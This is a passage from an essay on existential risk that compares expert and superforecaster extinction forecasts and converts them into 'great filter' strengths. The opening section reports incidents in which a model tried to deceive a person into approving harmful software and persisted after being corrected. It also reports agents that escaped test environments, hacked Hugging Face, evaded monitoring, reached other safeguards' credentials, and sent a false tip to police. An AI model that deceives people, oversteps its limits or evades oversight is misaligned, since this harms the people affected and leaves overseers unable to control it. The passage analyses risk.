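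Instructions did not always work either. In a separate test that summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person into approving harmful software. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but still found it very hard to get it to abandon the attack. The company says its newer models are less likely to do this.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours before anyone intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

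These incidents show that capable agents will break rules to finish a task, and that their developers may be slow to notice. But the agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a good test result, and people could still shut the tests down once they understood what was happening.

### How to count a near miss

A false alarm that someone catches can be evidence of a fragile system or of a safeguard that works. Simply counting such cases cannot settle which. Suppose there have been *n* false alarms in 81 years and none has led to war. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance that any one of them leads to war is below about 3/*n*. There are *n*/81 alarms a year, so the yearly chance of war is below

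(*n*/81) × (3/*n*) = 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent.

The *n* cancels, leaving almost the same limit as before, because a historian who finds twice as many false alarms also finds twice as many that somebody stopped.

A record of near misses is more useful if it shows how many safeguards each alarm passed. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, then out of 1,000 alarms, about 100 will pass the first, ten will pass the second, and one will pass all three and start a war. If a country finds that ten alarms have reached its last safeguard, it has reason to worry, even if that safeguard has always held. The alarms of 1979 and 1983 both ended before any leader had to decide whether to launch.

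The attack on Hugging Face got past the test environment, a monitoring alarm and the staff who reviewed it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The safeguards also weren't independent in the way that a satellite and radar are, because agents that got past one safeguard could reach the credentials of another, while a faulty satellite doesn't tamper with the radar.

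Incidents per year are a poor way to compare technologies, because even for AI alone the totals depend on who is counting and what they count. California says in its lawsuit of 16 November 2026 that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of lost control but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these allegations, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 outside organisations that its agents may have affected them. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

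The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found its three breaches when it audited about 141,000 test runs. Some dated back to April, but the company would have counted none before the audit in July. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," the former American defence official Gregory Allen says in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

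Incidents also vary in severity, and some fields disclose more of them than others. Anthropic has disclosed that a model sent a false tip about a murder to a police website, which marked it as spam. Armed forces keep most of their failures secret, and Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s. Nobody has established which laboratory released the influenza of 1977. If AI companies report fifty incidents in a year and nuclear powers report none, AI may be more dangerous, or its developers may look harder for incidents and disclose more of them.

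Near misses can also make a technology safer, because people learn from them what to repair. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" and introduced more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. The escape in September shows that such repairs can fail. Even so, a danger that first produces many small accidents gives each civilisation several chances to learn, so it is a weaker candidate for a filter than one that comes without warning.

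### From accident to extinction

To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that people would have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time. None of these accidents came close to testing whether all of those conditions could be met.

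The false alarms are evidence about whether a mistake could start a nuclear war, and a war would be only the first step towards extinction. The influenza of 1977 showed that a virus can leave storage and spread around the world, but not whether any virus could kill everyone. A thousand more escapes of mild strains would not show that either, because a pathogen's deadliness does not depend on how often laboratories leak. The AI agents escaped their tests, but they never had to keep running against determined human opposition or maintain power stations and chip factories without people.

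The yearly risk of extinction from accidents can be written as

accidents per year × share that escape control × share of those that kill everyone.

Better reporting can improve the estimate of the first number, and near misses give some idea of the second. The third might be one in a hundred or one in a billion, depending on the technology. Those values differ by a factor of ten million, so even a perfect count of accidents would leave the risk almost as uncertain as before.

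## Expert forecasts compared

Accident records don't show what share of disasters would kill everyone, so researchers have asked people to estimate the whole risk directly. Typical answers for human extinction by 2100 range from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The main estimates come from four exercises, which differed in their questions and participants.

| Exercise | Date | Respondents | Worst outcome in the question | Period | Method |
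|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey | July 2008 | People at a conference on catastrophic risks | Human extinction | To 2100 | Informal questionnaire |
| Ord's *The Precipice* | 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Personal judgement |
| Persuasion tournament | June to October 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | Four rounds of forecasts and debate, with prizes |
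| Collaboration on AI | April and May 2023 | 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts | Existential catastrophe from AI | To 2100 | Structured debate |

In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) warn readers to treat the Oxford figures cautiously. For example, they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant a probability of zero.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that Ord's figures cover anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia.

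The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics and no more than about two years ahead.

The next table gives median answers, except for Ord's. In the Oxford survey, "mass death" means at least a billion deaths, and in the tournament it means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

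| Danger | Source | Mass death | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Oxford survey | 5% | 5% | – |
| | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | – |
| | AI experts | 12% | 3% | – |
| | Ord | – | – | 10% |
| | Collaboration: sceptics | – | – | 0.12% |
| | Collaboration: worried experts | – | – | 20% |
| Engineered pathogens | Oxford survey | 10% | 2% | – |
| | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | – |
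| | Ord | – | – | 3.3% |
| All pathogens | Biology experts | – | 1.01% | – |
| Nuclear war | Oxford survey | 10% | 1% | – |
| | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | – |
| | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | – |
| | Ord | – | – | 0.1% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | Oxford survey | 10% | 5% | – |
| Nanotechnology accident | Oxford survey | 1% | 0.5% | – |
| All causes | Oxford survey | – | 19% | – |
| | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | – |
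| | All experts | 20% | 6% | – |
| | Ord | – | – | 1 in 6 |

The tournament's weakest figures are those for pathogens. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, explains that the organisers kept these questions out of the debate because participants might have come up with dangerous ideas. The organisers put the questions in separate surveys, and only seven biology experts answered the final one.

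### The order is steadier than the numbers

AI ranks first for the worst outcome in all of these comparisons, although in 2008 it tied with nanotechnology weapons. Engineered pathogens usually rank above nuclear war, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. The experts' figures put engineered pathogens higher, but each group of experts was judging its own subject. Williams reports that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk last, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' medians.

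The ranking of risks by their chance of causing mass death depends on which group made the forecasts. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and the Oxford respondents rated AI below nuclear war, engineered pandemics and nanotechnology weapons. Both groups put AI at the top only for human extinction. Among the tournament's experts, AI was ahead even for mass death, since the AI experts gave it a 12 per cent chance of causing it and the nuclear experts gave nuclear war 8 per cent. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching figure for mass death gives a rough chance that a disaster of that size would lead to extinction.

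| Danger | Oxford survey | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% | 18% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 50% | – | – |
| Engineered pathogens | 20% | 1% | – |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 2% | 7% |

These are ratios of medians, and no respondent gave them directly. They still suggest that the test of completeness accounts for much of AI's rank for extinction. In the tournament, forecasters who doubted that nuclear war could cause extinction pointed to people on Pacific islands and the Arctic tundra, whom nobody would have reason to bomb. Some made the same objection about AI, which they thought would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places, but evidently fewer forecasters accepted it.

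The estimates vary enormously. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens is 200 times lower than the Oxford survey's. For AI, the worried experts in the collaboration gave a probability about 170 times as high as the sceptics' figure. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes that margin as surprisingly narrow, and the spread of other people's estimates supports this criticism.

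### What happened to nanotechnology

In 2008 many people who studied these risks took nanotechnology as seriously as AI. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had named both as technologies that could transform humanity's prospects. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), Phoenix and Treder argued that molecular manufacturing posed new global dangers, mainly through misuse.

By 2020 nanotechnology no longer had its own estimate. Ord grouped it with dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments as "other" risks, and gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance. The tournament's questions covered AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, and nanotechnology came up only as one way an AI might kill people.

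This change probably happened because other fields moved faster. Nobody has built a free-living molecular machine that copies itself, while AI and genetic engineering have advanced quickly. The best-known argument against grey goo can't explain the change, because Phoenix and Drexler published it four years before the Oxford survey. It also deals with accidents, which the Oxford respondents already rated ten times less likely than weapons to cause extinction. Slow progress on such machines is a good reason to lower a forecast that stops at 2100, but it doesn't show that the weapons would be less deadly if someone eventually made them.

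The fall may also be smaller than it looks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that at least some of Ord's five other risks must rank well above nuclear war, and nanotechnology may be one of them. If nanotechnology accounted for a quarter of the group's risk, its probability would be 0.5 per cent, five times his figure for nuclear war. Some of the risk has also been reclassified, because deaths from nanomachines designed by an AI would now count as deaths from AI.

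### Ord's revision

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed his estimates. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest power of ten and none had changed by that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes with no clear overall direction.

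On nuclear war, Ord cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work to reduce nuclear dangers, had also stopped funding it. Ord's original figure was low partly because he knew of no scientific mechanism by which a war with present arsenals could cause human extinction. Much larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

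On pandemics, he was impressed that several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but disappointed by how little governments then spent on preparing for something worse. On AI, he took some comfort from the shift to language models, which are not agents by nature, unlike the game-playing systems that led the field when he wrote the book. That shift is less reassuring now that developers run language models as agents, and such agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

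### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The experts in the tournament were more worried than the superforecasters about every danger, and the gap was widest for AI. Some of the difference probably comes from who took part. Readers of the institute's announcement point out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

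The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave a high risk for AI tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowing a lot about computers should not raise someone's estimate of the risk from pathogens, so a person's general outlook seems to affect all of their answers.

The groups also disagreed for reasons specific to each danger. The experts' estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons was twice the superforecasters' for mass death but seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Among forecasters who tried to start from history, some counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two relevant events. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

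The two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological attacks, but the experts gave a much higher total for pathogens. Williams suggests that some people may not have connected their total with the routes that lead to it, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen.

Much of the disagreement about AI is about timing. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the institute, reports that a survey after the tournament asked people to estimate the chance of extinction if AI could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070.

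| Question about extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if such AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if such AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap between the two groups shrinks by only a third when both assume the technology arrives, so the superforecasters' doubts about its arrival explain only part of the disagreement. The gap shrinks much more when the forecasts cover another century. The superforecasters apparently expected the danger to develop more slowly, so a question that ends in 2100 exaggerates how much the two groups disagree.

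### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers hoped debate would bring the two sides closer to agreement, and paid participants for persuasive arguments. Few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when nobody could embarrass them by proving them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

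The format may be partly responsible. Participants argued in written comments, and one recalls that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details of the question had faded from memory.

The 2023 collaboration was smaller and dealt only with AI, but its two groups also remained far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute reports their forecasts, given above, as 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. The journalist Dylan Matthews argues that a lack of information can't be the cause, because hearing so many new facts and opposing views would then have changed people's minds more. That seems right, but two groups can fail to persuade each other whichever of them is correct, so the deadlock is not evidence for either side.

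### Forecasts that nobody can score

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. The best scorers gave lower estimates of risk than their colleagues. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for superforecasters as a whole. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the whole group.

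This would favour the lower estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict disasters well. Hadshar finds some evidence that skill at predicting opinions is linked to accuracy on short-term questions, but no conclusive evidence for long-term ones. Superforecasters also scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

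The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 short-term questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that experts did about as well overall as superforecasters, who are usually trusted because of their record. Both groups underestimated AI progress. They thought it unlikely that a system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did so that July. That mistake is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did, though it is little evidence of whether such AI would kill anyone.

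The forecasts can be compared with the outcome only if humanity survives, and survival to 2100 would barely distinguish them. The superforecasters put the probability of survival at 99 per cent and the experts put it at 94 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. Humanity would have to survive 58 such periods, roughly 4,500 years, for the evidence to favour them by 20 to one.

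The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than any of these factors. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5 per cent to about one in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of unlikely events. One of its employees thinks the tournament's participants were less easily swayed, because most experts already had firm views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still change a forecast tenfold.

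### From forecasts to filter strength

A probability of extinction *p* converts to a filter strength of −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *p*). The last column below shows how long the same level of risk would have to last to add one order of magnitude to the filter. These conversions are new calculations. Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people would survive.

| Source | Probability | Filter strength for the period | Years to add one order of magnitude |
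|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey | 19% | 0.09 | 1,000 |
| Ord | 1 in 6 | 0.08 | 1,300 |
| Experts in the tournament | 6% | 0.03 | 2,900 |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.004 | 18,000 |

The most worried group's probability is 19 times the least worried group's, but over a single century both amount to a filter strength of less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's 0.08, but it helps explain a silent sky only if the AI leaves nothing visible behind. Without AI, Ord's figure falls to about 0.03.

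The formula treats a probability as a share of civilisations, but a forecaster may not mean it that way, as with the odds of a physics disaster. Someone who gives AI a one in ten chance of ending humanity may expect one civilisation in ten to die this way, which is a strength of 0.05. Someone else may give the same odds because they think there is a one in ten chance that no species can control advanced AI, and that otherwise nearly every species can.

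A low forecast counts against a filter that strikes soon. Anyone who is 50 per cent sure that some invention kills nearly every civilisation within a century of reaching our stage should give humanity about a 50 per cent chance of dying out in that century. The median forecasts range from 1 to 19 per cent, so the typical respondent is evidently less sure than that. But all of these forecasts could be accurate even if a fatal invention is 500 years away.

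Repeated risk could turn a weak filter into a strong one. At Ord's one in six per century, a civilisation's chance of survival would fall by 22 orders of magnitude after about 28,000 years. At the superforecasters' rate, this would take nearly 400,000 years, still within the million years Hanson allows for a species to begin expanding. Both figures assume that all civilisations face the same risk, that it never falls, and that they do not spread to other planets in the meantime.

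Ord hopes that humanity will reach what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk is low and institutions keep it low. If the risk starts at one in six per century and halves every century, the total strength never exceeds about 0.15, and 70 per cent of civilisations survive indefinitely. If it instead stays at one in six per century for a thousand years and then halves every thousand years, the forecast for the first century is the same, but the strength approaches 1.5 and about 3 per cent survive.
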